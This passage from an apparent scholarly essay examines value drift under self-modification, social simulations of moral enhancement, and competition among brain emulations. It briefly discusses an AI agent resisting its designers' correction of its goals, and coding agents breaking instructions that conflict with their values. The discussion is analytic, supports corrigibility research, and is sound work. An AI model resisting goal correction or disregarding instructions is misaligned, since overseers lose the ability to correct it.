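Keeping one's goals also has drawbacks. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified goal. If the designers meant its utility function to change as it learned, it would want to modify itself to stop learning. A person like this would welcome new facts but refuse to hear any argument that might change what they want for its own sake, which would rule out much of what people hope to gain from reflection. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025)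 describes a way to construct goals under which an agent never gains by blocking changes to its goals that arrive through an approved channel. People might likewise let arguments, but not bribes, change their values, if they could tell the two apart.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality requires an agent to protect its goals. If the robot stops wanting to play chess, it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has, because chess is no longer its goal. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic replied that people will probably build AI systems that judge the whole future by the systems' present values, since humans roughly do so themselves. This reply describes the realistic agent. The theorem shows how such an agent would behave, but not that every rational agent must be one.

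### How small errors grow

Everitt and colleagues assumed that agents choose perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) asked what happens if agents make small errors. For each of four kinds of error, they worked out the most an agent could lose, judged by the correct standard. The examples below use γ = 0.9 and, in the first three rows, an error of ε = 0.01.

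| Error | Most the agent can lose, looking ahead from step t | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Its choices are slightly worse than the best | ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, 1.03 at step 45, 10 from step 67 |
| Its utility function is slightly wrong | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| Its beliefs about the world are slightly wrong | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |
| It discounts the future too fast | About (2δᵏ − 1)/(1 − δ) | 0.84 if δ = 0.91 |

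In the last row, δ is the correct discount factor and k is the number of steps the agent's own discounting takes to halve a reward. The greatest possible loss is about 11 in that row and 10 in the others.

Of these errors, only imperfect choice gets worse over time. An agent with slightly wrong beliefs or goals still makes the best choices by its own standards, so it never turns itself into something it would consider worse. An agent that chooses imperfectly may do so. Suppose it will accept a loss of up to 0.01. Any loss its successor causes comes one step later and counts for only nine tenths as much, so the agent may accept a successor that tolerates a loss of 0.0111. That successor may accept another that tolerates 0.0123, and so on. The tolerated loss, which would have stayed at 0.01 without self-modification, grows by about 11 per cent per step until it reaches the largest loss possible.

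Tětek and colleagues construct an example in which this happens. Each version of the agent acts perfectly until a certain step, and every version after that acts as badly as possible. At the start, the disaster is so far away that discounting reduces the loss to 0.01. This is a worst case, and they do not claim that most agents would do so badly. More patient agents deteriorate more slowly. With γ = 0.99, the same error would take more than 900 steps to reach the maximum. An agent that really does care less about later years has lost only 0.01 by its own standards. The danger is greater for people who care about the distant future but ignore it because it is hard to plan for. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes formal results of this kind as conditional on their assumptions about agents.

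### Gandhi and the pill

People could also lose their values through a series of edits that each seemed reasonable at the time. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines that someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would make him a murderer. Gandhi refuses because he does not want anyone to die. He then gets the same offer for a pill that would make him only 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. He accepts, since he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and could give the money to charity.

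The offer is then repeated. Gandhi might decide in advance to take five pills, because he can be sure of keeping to his ideals only if he retains at least 95 per cent of his original pacifism. But after five pills he cares slightly less about pacifism than when he made the plan, and he may think 90 per cent would be fine. At 90 per cent he may think the same about 85. If he accepts the pills one at a time, and each removes 1 per cent of his remaining reluctance, he has half of his original reluctance after 69 pills and about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰) after 100.

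Whether Gandhi should take the first pill depends on whether he can control what he does later. Suppose he values the $1 million he gets for each pill at 1 and thinks the harm from taking n pills is n²/10. Five pills are then best, with a net value of 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. Ten are worth nothing, and a hundred are worth −900. But if each later Gandhi measures harm from his own new starting point, the next pill always seems to be worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so he always takes it. He should take five pills if he can stop there, but if he foresees that he can't stop, he should refuse even the first, as a realistic agent would.

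Alexander's remedy is a "Schelling fence", a fairly arbitrary limit that an agent commits to in advance and treats as special. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. He needs such a penalty because, at 95 per cent, he will want to move the fence to 90. Alexander has the same problem when he plans to stop playing a computer game at midnight. At midnight, another ten minutes of play seems worth more than ten minutes of sleep, and it still does at 12:10. People who could edit their minds might have a better remedy. Gandhi could remove his willingness to take a sixth pill, though this would work only as long as nobody gave him a reason to restore it.

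Whether such drift brings people's values closer depends on who takes the pills. If two people give pacifism weights of 80 and 40 and both take a hundred pills, they end up at about 29 and 15, and the gap falls from 40 points to 15. If only the second person takes the pills, the gap grows to 65.

### When one person's values become more extreme

Goal preservation keeps a moderate person moderate, and by the same reasoning it keeps a fanatic fanatical. In the earlier example, someone divides 100 points among family (40), fairness (30) and knowledge (30). If this person removed fairness, their future choices would usually be worse, and never better, by their present weights. A realistic agent would therefore keep all three values.

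Competing values are more likely to disappear when something interferes with this reasoning. In one of Omohundro's exceptions, an agent deletes parts of its utility function that it does not expect to use, which would remove the values that apply least often. In another, the agent adds a desire for revenge as a deterrent, a harsh value that it might not otherwise want. People also have moods, and someone furious with a neighbour could delete the wish to forgive, which would otherwise have outlasted the anger.

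Values can also become lopsided if each edit makes the next one larger. Suppose the person with weights of 40, 30 and 30 strengthens each value in proportion to its present weight, by squaring the three numbers and scaling them back to a total of 100. Over four edits, family rises from 40 points to 47, then 61, then 83, then 98. A second person who starts with 30 for family, 30 for fairness and 40 for knowledge and makes the same edits ends with 98 for knowledge. The two people started 10 points apart on both family and knowledge, and they end 97 points apart on each.

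If both people instead take the square roots of their weights, because they want to strengthen the values they have neglected, the highest weight falls from 40 to about 37 percent in the first round and approaches a third in later rounds. Both people become more moderate and more alike. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether people edit their minds to pursue their strongest value or to restore a balance, and we can't learn from these models which they would do.

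A change can also make later correction harder. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that when an AI agent edits itself to perform better now, it may damage its ability to learn from feedback later. Similarly, a person who removed their self-doubt might act more decisively but be much harder to persuade that removing it was a mistake. Strong values may also resist change when no one edits them deliberately. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents were slow to drift from strongly held values, such as security, and readily broke instructions that opposed them. This work considers agents one at a time, so it leaves out imitation, which might pull an extreme individual back toward the people around them.

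### Choosing for a self with other values

The realistic agent relies only on the judgement of its present self, while the hedonistic agent relies only on the judgements of its future selves. Philosophers have looked for an approach between these two, because ordinary people face a milder version of the same choice. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience that changes a person's values a "personally transformative experience", and becoming a parent is a standard example. Someone who cares little about children might come to care about their own child more than anything else. That person has to decide whether to judge parenthood by the values they have now or by the ones they expect to acquire.

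In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew (2019) proposes that people whose values may change make decisions using a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. He rejects several simpler answers, including the idea that people's real values never change. In *Choosing for changing selves I*, a blog post about deciding whether to become a parent, he compares the decision to one made on behalf of a group. Future selves deserve some weight because the decision affects them, and past selves may deserve some because their sacrifices put the present self where it is.

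Suppose a woman rates life as a parent at 4 and life without children at 7. She expects that she would rate parenthood at 9 if she had a child, and would still rate childlessness at 7 if she did not. Leaving out her past selves for simplicity, if her present and future selves count equally, parenthood scores (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5 and childlessness scores 7, so she should remain childless. If her future self gets 60 per cent of the weight, parenthood also scores 7 and the options tie. Above that, she should have the child. Two people with identical values could therefore choose differently because they disagree about how much their future selves should count.

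Deliberate editing makes the weights more important, because people could edit themselves to approve of the result. Pettigrew discusses a similar problem with nudges, which steer people toward an option by slightly changing how a choice is presented. By one test, a nudge is legitimate if the person it affects would approve of it. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein worried that this test gives the wrong answer when a nudge changes people's values, since they may approve afterwards only because it worked. Suppose the woman could take a drug that would make her rate any life at 10, and that she currently rates a life on the drug at 0. With equal weights, the drug scores 5 and she refuses it. If her future self had a weight of 75 per cent, the drug would score 7.5, which is higher than her present life. Anyone who uses a weighted average therefore needs a reason to give less weight to selves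 whose approval comes from the edit.

### Whether fixed utility functions describe people

The formal models assume that an agent starts with a definite utility function. To predict how a person would use a new power to change himself, we would need a function based on his past choices that also predicted which changes he would accept. A function chosen after the fact to fit whatever he did cannot do this. As Everitt and colleagues note, any pattern of behaviour is optimal for some utility function, namely one that gives the highest score to behaving in exactly that way. Such a function exists even for a man who gives up smoking, relapses and gives up again.

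People don't look much like the chess robot. As Pettigrew observes, their values change when they have children or move to a new country, and their political views change as they grow older. They often choose such experiences knowing they may come to want different things. Some of their preferences are circular, and some reverse when they are tempted, for example to finish a game at midnight. But it is easy to understand why Gandhi would refuse to become a murderer. People seem to protect a few of their values closely and leave the rest open to change, so a model that treats all values as fixed probably exaggerates how much disagreement would last.

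Enhancement might make the models more accurate. Omohundro argues that competition removes only the inconsistencies that rivals are currently exploiting, while an agent that can inspect and edit itself has a reason to remove all of them, including circular preferences like the one about pizza toppings. If enhanced people did this and then protected the result, the early edits would matter most, because small differences in how people resolved their inner conflicts could become permanent. But they would not have to protect the result, since a person with consistent values can still want experience and argument to change those values later.

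## A simulated population that chooses its own social preferences

Models of a single agent leave out the influence of other people. People who could edit their minds would see how others' new values worked out, and many would copy whatever seemed to go well. In *Modeling the Social Dynamics of Moral Enhancement*, Sandberg and Fabiano (2017) simulated a population in which everyone can do this, using imagined drugs that let people choose how much they care about others. They wanted to know whether cooperation would survive. Some critics of moral enhancement had argued that changing individuals does little to solve social problems, and others had argued that kinder people would be easier to dominate.

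### Social value orientation

Social value orientation (SVO) is the weight a person gives to their own outcome and to another person's. An individualist cares only about their own outcome, an altruist only about the other person's, and a prosocial person about both. A competitor wants to come out ahead, so they give the other person's outcome negative weight. Psychologists draw these orientations as directions on a ring, which also includes martyrs, who want to lose so that others gain, and sadomasochists, who want everyone to do badly.

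In *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011) introduced a test of social value orientation (SVO) in which people make six choices about how to split money with someone else. If a person keeps an average of A and gives an average of B, their SVO is the angle arctan((B − 50)/(A − 50)). Someone who keeps an average of 80 and gives 70 has an angle of about 34 degrees, which counts as prosocial, while an individualist's angle is close to zero. The study tested 56 students at a European university three times, and on average about 59 per cent were prosocial, 35 per cent individualist and 3 per cent competitive. Sandberg and Fabiano took their "typically human" population from this study.

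*Wherefore art thou competitors* (Liu, Stivers and colleagues, 2024) found similar figures in a much larger sample of 8,021 people from 31 countries and regions. The same test classified 55.8 per cent as prosocial, 41.6 per cent as individualist and 2.7 per cent as competitive. But a second test put competitors at 13.7 per cent of the people it could classify. One reason for the difference is that competitors and individualists prefer the same option in four of the first test's six choices.

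Each agent in the simulation has a list of weights, w, showing how strongly it leans toward each orientation. Two fixed lists show how much an agent with each orientation values its own benefit (α) and the other agent's (β). If the agent receives S and the other receives O, its satisfaction is S(w·α) + O(w·β), where w·α means multiplying each weight by the matching number in α and adding the results. The table shows the satisfaction of agents with a single orientation when their own benefit is 3 and the other's is 1. Sandberg and Fabiano give the numbers for the altruist and the prosocial agent, and the other rows follow the same pattern.

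| Orientation | Value of own benefit | Value of other's benefit | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualist | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Prosocial | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Altruist | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Competitor | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Martyr | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Sadomasochist | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |

An agent halfway between individualist and prosocial would weight its own benefit at 0.75 and the other's at 0.25, so its satisfaction would be 2.5. The simulation also records each agent's "vitality", which is its own benefit, or 3 in every row. An agent can therefore be very satisfied even when its vitality is close to zero.

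### How the simulation runs

A standard run has 100 agents and lasts 5,000 rounds, called epochs. The agents start with either random or typically human orientations. In each epoch, every agent plays ten games with random partners. Each player in a game chooses one of two actions, and the two choices together determine the benefit each player receives. The program either draws these benefits at random from a normal distribution or takes them from a well-known game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

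The agents know one another's preferences. They convert the benefits into satisfaction and then play a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither agent could gain by changing only its own. A strategy can be mixed, so that an agent chooses each action with a certain probability.

At the end of the epoch, each agent compares itself with others and shifts its orientation toward those of agents that did better. It may consider random agents, a few celebrities, agents with orientations close to its own, or whichever agent seems most successful. It can judge success by the other agent's satisfaction or by how satisfied it would have been with the other agent's outcome. These standards can conflict, since a martyr that has lost everything may be delighted, while an individualist would be dissatisfied with the same outcome.

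The agent then updates its weights by the rule w_new = (1 − r)w_old + r·w_other, where r is the imitation rate. If r is 0.1 and an agent with a prosocial weight of 0.2 copies one with a weight of 0.8, its own weight rises to 0.26. A weighting also has a 1 per cent chance of changing at random, which represents people who try something very different, on purpose or by accident.

In some runs, Sandberg and Fabiano added a poverty threshold. The program removed agents whose vitality was too low, usually the bottom 5 per cent, and replaced each with a typical human or a copy of another agent. This added selection to imitation, because some orientations disappeared along with the agents that held them.

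### Two places to end up

Without a poverty threshold, populations that started at random and played random games always converged, becoming prosocial in some runs and sadomasochistic in others. Both kinds of population can satisfy all their members. Two prosocial players both want the highest total benefit and two sadomasochists both want the lowest, so in either pair the same outcome is best for both players. But when two competitors play, one has a satisfaction of (S − O)/2 and the other (O − S)/2, which always add up to zero. The satisfactions of two martyrs also add up to zero, so agents tend to abandon both orientations.

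The random games do not favour kindness. If benefits are negative as often as positive, reversing the sign of every benefit and every weight leaves everyone's satisfaction unchanged, so the two end states are symmetric. The poverty threshold breaks this symmetry because sadomasochists make one another poor. Removing the poorest 5 per cent almost always made the sadomasochistic state unstable, and higher thresholds made the prosocial state more robust. With a threshold near 1 per cent, the population became a fluctuating mixture of prosocial and sadistic agents, even if it started with typical human preferences.

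Of the two end states, the prosocial one is much closer to where people are now, since most people already lie between individualist and prosocial. The sadomasochistic one is on the far side of the ring.

Most other changes to the model had little effect. Agents became slightly more antisocial when they played Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to back down. Celebrities with unusual values could pull much of the population toward those values for a while. A high imitation rate left only a few orientations at a time, and the population moved between them in steps. The choice between the two standards of success made no visible difference, perhaps because most agents were similar enough to judge outcomes in much the same way.

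The outcome did depend on which changes were available. If agents could alter only their prosocial and individualist weights, the prosocial state held up well even with a very low poverty threshold. Real drugs might be limited in this way, but Sandberg and Fabiano think it is hard to predict which would be developed or in what order. They also expect less demand for moral enhancers than for cognitive ones, because people seem reluctant to alter traits such as kindness.

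### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and the partner gets 0. An individualist defects, but a prosocial player cooperates because that raises the players' average benefit from 5 to 7 if the partner cooperates, and from 4 to 5 if the partner defects.

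When the agents played this game, the population alternated between mostly cooperating and mostly defecting. Individualists could exploit a population of cooperators, and prosocial agents could invade a population of defectors. Orientations often shifted slowly for a long time before behaviour changed suddenly, once the number of credible cooperators crossed a threshold. An observer who looked only at behaviour would therefore misjudge when the agents' values had changed.

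Some moves toward cooperation made the agents less satisfied even though their payoffs rose. With the payoffs above, for example, a sadomasochist has a satisfaction of −4 when both players defect and −7 when both cooperate. Sandberg and Fabiano conclude that people who each try to increase their own satisfaction can end up reducing everyone's, just as people who each pursue their own benefit can make everyone poorer.

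They also found that the sadomasochistic state was unstable in this game, even without a poverty threshold, because sadomasochists had trouble coordinating. This must depend on the payoffs. In the example, two sadomasochists would both defect, for a total of 8. If mutual defection gave each player 6, the lowest total would be 10, when only one of them defects, and they would have to work out which one should.

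Complete convergence can also make a population fragile. A uniform group of cooperators cooperates very reliably, but unlike a more varied population, it has no subgroup that resists outsiders who defect. Similarly, a uniform population of defectors can't start cooperating without outside help. Sandberg and Fabiano compare these "moral monocultures" to fields planted with a single crop, and warn that too much imitation could destabilise a society.

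### An agent that looks ahead

The agents described so far copy one another without considering what will happen next. Sandberg and Fabiano also modelled a single agent that imagines having a different orientation, works out how it would then act, and judges the results by its present orientation. The realistic agent in the previous section judges changes in the same way but never gives up its terminal values, whereas some agents in this model do.

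An individualist surrounded by typical humans gets more for itself, on average, if it becomes prosocial or altruistic. An altruist does better, by its own standard, if it starts to care about itself as well. If everyone else has random orientations, an individualist has reason to become an altruist and then, as an altruist, has reason to change back, so it keeps switching. A prosocial agent has no reason to change in either setting. Sandberg and Fabiano suggest that this unique stability may help explain why humans are as they are.

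These agents change their values because their partners respond to what they want as well as to what they do. Suppose an individualist plays the Prisoner's Dilemma above with a partner who weights their own payoff at 0.65 and the individualist's at 0.35. This partner prefers to cooperate with a cooperator (a weighted payoff of 7 rather than 6.5) and to defect against a defector (4 rather than 3.5). The partner expects an individualist to defect, so both defect and get 4 each. If the individualist becomes prosocial and the partner knows it, both cooperate and get 7 each, which is better even by the individualist's original standard. With a fully prosocial partner, the individualist would do better not to change, because that partner would cooperate anyway and the individualist could get 10 by defecting.

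Sandberg and Fabiano's formal test leaves out how others respond to an agent's new preferences. It says an agent should change its utility function from U to U′ if U(a*′, o) − U(a*, o) > 0, where a* is the best action under U, a*′ is the best action under U′, and o is what everyone else does. If o stays the same, no agent can pass this test, because a* is already the best reply to o under U. An agent can gain only if others act differently once they know its new preferences. The result therefore depends on people being able to see one another's values, and someone who could convincingly fake a prosocial edit would have less reason to make a real one.

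The claim of unique stability is also too strong for a population with random orientations. If those orientations are spread evenly around the ring, the two states are again mirror images, and a sadomasochist has no more reason to change than a prosocial agent does. The symmetry disappears among typical humans. The model also changes only one agent at a time, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if everyone looked ahead at once.

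### How much of the convergence is built in

Sandberg and Fabiano's update rule is a form of imitation, which can make people's values converge without giving anyone new reasons, as the first section explained. Suppose that in each round, every member of a large population moves a tenth of the way toward someone chosen at random. The variance of any one weight is then multiplied by 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 each round, so only about 14 per cent remains after ten rounds. If 1 per cent of the population also had their weights redrawn at random from the original distribution each round, the variance would settle at about 5 per cent of its starting level. Values would therefore converge even if people's success did not affect who copied them.

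The simulation provides little evidence that people who could choose their values would converge, because it assumes that they imitate one another. People who guarded their terminal values as the realistic agent does would not imitate others. The orientations the population ends up with are more informative, since they depend on which ones do well in the games.

Whether the population would end up prosocial depends on the poverty threshold. Sandberg and Fabiano point out that in most developed countries death rates are fairly low even among the very poor, although extreme poverty still discourages ways of living that lead to it. They think the realistic threshold is below 5 per cent and quite possibly below 1 per cent. At that level the model has no single stable end state, unless people can change only their prosocial and individualist leanings. Their main result, a broadly stable prosocial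 population, therefore depends on harsher selection than they consider likely.

The replacements may also help to keep the population near the human average. If the program replaces five of the 100 agents with typical humans in every epoch, an agent lasts about 20 epochs on average, and newcomers with ordinary values keep arriving. This can't be the whole explanation, because the results were very similar, though more varied, when the replacements were copies of existing agents. But if 13.7 per cent of the newcomers were competitors, instead of about 3 per cent, the population might behave differently.

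Values also predict behaviour much more closely in the simulation than in real people. When Murphy and colleagues had 100 people take their test and then play a single Prisoner's Dilemma for money, the correlation between SVO and cooperation was only 0.24. Changing someone's orientation might therefore change their behaviour much less than the model assumes.

### When people heed only those near them

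Imitation need not lead to uniformity if people ignore those who differ too much from them. Bounded-confidence models are based on this idea. Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues presented such models in 2000, as did Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause independently, according to Lorenz's *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (2007). Hegselmann and Krause's *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence* (2002) uses them to study when discussion leads to consensus, to two camps or to many fragments.

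In Hegselmann and Krause's version, everyone holds an opinion between 0 and 1. At each step, each person adopts the average of their own opinion and all others within a distance ε of it. Suppose six people start at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If ε is 0.25, the first three move to 0.2 and the others to 0.8, and they stay there because the two groups are more than ε apart. If ε is 0.45, the people at 0.3 and 0.7 are close enough to influence each other. They gradually draw the groups together, and after four steps everyone is at 0.5.

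This process always stops after a finite number of steps. As *On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (2026) explains, any two people then either hold the same opinion or hold opinions more than ε apart. In Deffuant's version, people meet in pairs, and if their opinions are close enough, each moves partway toward the other. *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020) gives the approximate number of final clusters as 1/(2r), where r is the largest difference in opinion at which people still influence each other, so r = 0.1 would give about five clusters.

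Greater openness usually produces fewer clusters, but not always. *Equivalent bounded confidence processes* (2025) mentions an example, found by Hegselmann, in which a slight increase in ε turns a consensus into five clusters. This may happen because people in the middle join a large cluster sooner and so stop connecting it to the others.

Sandberg and Fabiano tried a rule of this kind by letting agents copy only those with similar orientations, but it had little effect. They do not explain why, though random change is probably part of the reason. Mäs, Flache and Helbing (2010), in *Individualization as Driving Force of Clustering Phenomena in Humans*, note that models with continuous opinions predict uniformity in the long run unless the groups are perfectly separated. In the simulation, if each of the 100 agents has a 1 per cent chance of changing at random, about one changes per epoch.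 Over 5,000 epochs, many of these agents will land between clusters and connect them.

The games also pull separate groups in the same direction. In a pure bounded-confidence model, a group that hears nobody else has no reason to move. In the simulation, its members still notice which of their close neighbours do best, and the games reward the same orientations everywhere. The listening distance may also have been large. *Probabilistic analysis of agent-based opinion formation models* finds that bounded confidence mostly leads to perfect consensus, especially when that distance is large. A population that starts with typical human orientations is already concentrated between individualist and prosocial, so most agents can hear most others from the start.

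Real groups with different values would not necessarily merge, because people who could edit their minds could also edit how much others influence them. A sect might make its members indifferent to outsiders and remove the taste for novelty that occasionally leads someone to defect, which would keep it almost completely separate.

### Kindness within groups and hostility between them

Unlike people, agents in the simulation care equally about everyone they meet. In *Cross-national social preferences across 25 nations*, Clemens, Orifici and colleagues had 6,182 people divide real money with recipients from each of 25 nations. People were more generous toward nations culturally similar to their own and less generous where there was conflict. People from wealthy nations were also especially generous toward poorer ones, so loyalty alone does not explain the pattern.

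People with a kinder orientation may also favor their own group more. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* found that the odds of a participant making a prosocial choice were about 4.6 times as high when the other person belonged to the participant's own group. This gap was larger among prosocial participants than selfish ones, though in some countries the reverse was true. The study compared people who already differed, so it can't show whether making a selfish person prosocial would widen the gap.

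*Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* represents such preferences with the formula u = x + αxᵢ + γxₒ, where x is a person's own payoff, xᵢ is the payoff of a member of their group and xₒ is the payoff of an outsider. (Here α and γ are single numbers, unlike the lists in the simulation.) Suppose an act lowers the person's own payoff by 1, gives a fellow member 2 and takes 5 from an outsider. With α = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, its value is −1 + 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.9, so the person won't do it. If a drug raises α to 0.9 and leaves γ alone, the value becomes −1 + 1.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the person now harms the outsider because they care more about the fellow member. If the drug raises both to 0.9, the value is −1 + 1.8 − 4.5 = −3.7, and the person won't do it. The effect of a moral enhancement therefore depends on whose welfare it makes people care about.

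Sandberg and Fabiano acknowledge that their model omits such effects, and that these could reverse its results. They cite evidence that groups that cooperate most internally tend to cooperate least with other groups, and that competition between groups makes members contribute more to their own group. In a model of early human evolution by the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, cooperation could evolve only together with hostility to outsiders. Groups that cooperated with everyone lost to groups whose members would sacrifice themselves to fight for their own group. If this still applied, a population that used its new powers to become kind to everyone might not last beside one whose members had become kind only to each other. But the model describes small bands in the Palaeolithic, and modern states can restrain conflict in ways those bands could not.

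People might also find it harder to cooperate if they enhanced different abilities. In *Cognitive Diversity and Moral Enhancement*, Gyngell and Easteal argue that free access to cognitive enhancement could make minds more varied, since people would choose different improvements and some would choose none. For example, creativity may trade off against concentration, because people who are bad at shutting out irrelevant information tend to do well on tests of creativity. If some people enhanced their creativity and others their concentration, their abilities would become more different.

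Enhancement could also make people more alike. Drugs that mimic dopamine improve working memory most in people whose working memory is low, and almost everyone might want to think faster. A government could force everyone to have the same enhancements. Gyngell and Easteal leave open how enhancement would affect diversity overall, but think an increase is plausible in a liberal society.

They see benefits in such diversity because people who think differently can spot the flaws in one another's answers and are less likely to all get stuck on the same mediocre solution. A drug that raised everyone's intelligence but made them all reason the same way could therefore leave a population worse at solving problems.

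The drawback is that people find it hard to empathise with those who are very different from them, and people with different enhancements might also come to have different values. Gyngell and Easteal do not show that differences in thinking lead to differences in values, and a creative person and a methodical one can want the same things. But even if people's values stayed the same, communication could suffer. Gyngell and Easteal propose enhancing empathy at the same time, perhaps with a drug such as oxytocin. This would help only if it extended people's empathy to members of other groups, and if the people who had grown furthest apart were still willing to take it.

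## Brain emulations, copying and competition

In Sandberg and Fabiano's simulation, values spread mainly because agents imitated one another. If people could copy minds, values could also spread without persuasion. For example, someone who cared only about work could be copied a million times.

### How fast copying could change a population

Small differences in copying rates compound. Suppose 1 per cent of a population has one set of values and 99 per cent has another, and the smaller group grows 2 per cent faster each period. The ratio of the smaller group to the larger starts at 1/99 and rises by a factor of 1.02 per period. The groups are equal in size after n periods, where 1.02ⁿ = 99, so n = ln 99/ln 1.02, or about 232.

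| Period | Share of the faster-growing group | Chance that two random members have different values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% |
| 100 | 7% | 13% |
| 232 | 50% | 50% |
| 300 | 79% | 33% |
| 464 | 99% | 2% |

Disagreement rises until the groups are equal in size and then falls. An observer would conclude that values were diverging during the first 200 periods and converging after period 250, though the same process was at work throughout. The faster-growing group needs 5,800 years to reach half the population if a period is a human generation of 25 years, but only about four and a half years if a period is a week.

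The calculation assumes that copies keep their values. If 1 per cent of the faster-growing group instead adopts the other group's values in each period, the faster-growing group's share never rises above 49 per cent. If 2 per cent switch, the group slowly dies out despite its growth advantage. Selection can therefore spread a set of values only if drift away from them is slow compared with the growth advantage they bring.

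### What could change an emulation's values

A faithful emulation would at first want whatever its original wanted. In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of a society of emulations, Robin Hanson (2016) describes several things that could later change its values, including the speed at which it runs. He expects speeds from a millionth to a million times that of a human, with a typical emulation running about a thousand times as fast as a person (*Introduction*). After one calendar year, two copies of the same woman, one running at human speed and one at the typical speed, would be 999 years apart in experience. If values drift like the random walk in MacAskill's model, a thousand years would carry them about 32 times as far as one year would. Hanson expects a limit to this, because minds become less flexible as they age. He thinks that after a few centuries of experience, an emulation could no longer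 compete with younger ones and would have to retire.

Running faster could also isolate emulations. At a thousand times human speed, they would need to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality, because signals from further away would seem to take too long. Hanson expects groups that run at different speeds to develop different cultures. An emulation might also never experience hunger, illness or ageing. It might then care less about people who do, though nobody knows whether such concern depends on shared experience.

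Editing could change values more directly. Hanson assumes that brains will remain too poorly understood to redesign, so people will find only a limited set of useful tweaks. He thinks these are more likely to weaken an interest in art, sex or parenting than to remove a major human capacity. In *Embracing competitive developments* (2011), the neuroscientist Randal Koene argued that competition favours minds whose rewards are consistent and directed at survival, and that some minds will learn to modify their own rewards. Hanson also suggests that a depressed or lovesick emulation might go back to a version saved before the trouble began. This would undo any change that falling in love had made to its values.

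The choice of which minds to copy might matter more than any of this. A critic of Hanson's book asked on the economics website Econlib (2016) why emulations would not mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans. Another Econlib post points out that humans would at first control which brains they copied and the circumstances in which the copies woke up. It predicts that most people would feel little sympathy for emulations, and that a large majority of emulations would in effect be slaves. Hanson thinks slavery is possible but expects low wages to leave little profit in it. Either way, an owner who wanted obedient workers could find one person who was already obedient and run a million copies, without having to change anyone.

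### Shulman's superorganisms

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He called these groups superorganisms, by analogy with colonies of social insects.

His argument begins with the fact that copies of a saved emulation start with the same motives and loyalties. Its makers could learn what the copies were loyal to by giving some of them psychological tests, putting them in staged situations and monitoring their software directly. They could then run as many copies of a trusted version as they liked. Experience would normally cause the copies' values to diverge, so to keep this drift close to zero, each copy would agree to work for a short time and then be deleted and replaced by a fresh one.

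Some people would have to be willing to live like this. Shulman points out that many who have thought about personal identity believe psychological continuity is what matters, and they might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept it for a cause, as soldiers do. A 2009 survey asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. As Shulman notes, the survey asked only about a copy that continues from the original, whereas a deleted worker would leave behind other copies who do not remember its last hours. His argument requires only a few willing people, since all the copies could be made from them, but opinions about a thought experiment are weak evidence of how an emulation would behave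 when facing deletion.

Even a selfish emulation might have reason to create unselfish copies. Suppose A is about to become two copies, B and C, and cares equally about both. If B could give up 1 unit so that C gains 3, A would want B to do it, but B would refuse if it cared only about its own future. A therefore has reason to make B and C care about each other before they exist. A reasons like the realistic agent described earlier, but its copies need different values from its own. This is because A's concern for its own future covers both copies, whereas each copy's concern for its own future would cover only itself.

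Shulman next argues that superorganisms would be more productive. Their makers could save an emulation when it was rested and alert, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. He thinks this might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The makers could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, use the best performer as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Experiments on the emulation software would mostly leave copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them better workers. Self-interested emulations would rather escape than take part in these practices.

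Competition would then make the more productive emulations more numerous. As long as an emulation earns more than its hardware costs, someone can profit by making another, so wages fall until they barely cover the hardware. Suppose an hour of computing costs 10 and an ordinary emulation earns 10 in that hour. A superorganism whose copies each earn 12 can offer 11 for the hour and still make a profit, but the ordinary emulation can no longer pay for the hardware it runs on.

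A country could ban superorganisms, but Shulman expects that countries without a ban might grow so much faster that they came to dominate. Those countries might also be more willing to fight. He imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other with a surprise attack but would lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. This would be a catastrophe for ordinary individuals, but a superorganism could treat the loss as routine deletion, and the survivors would need to double only a little over three times to replace everyone. Shulman concludes that superorganisms would predominate unless some form of global governance prevented it.

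### Hanson's reply

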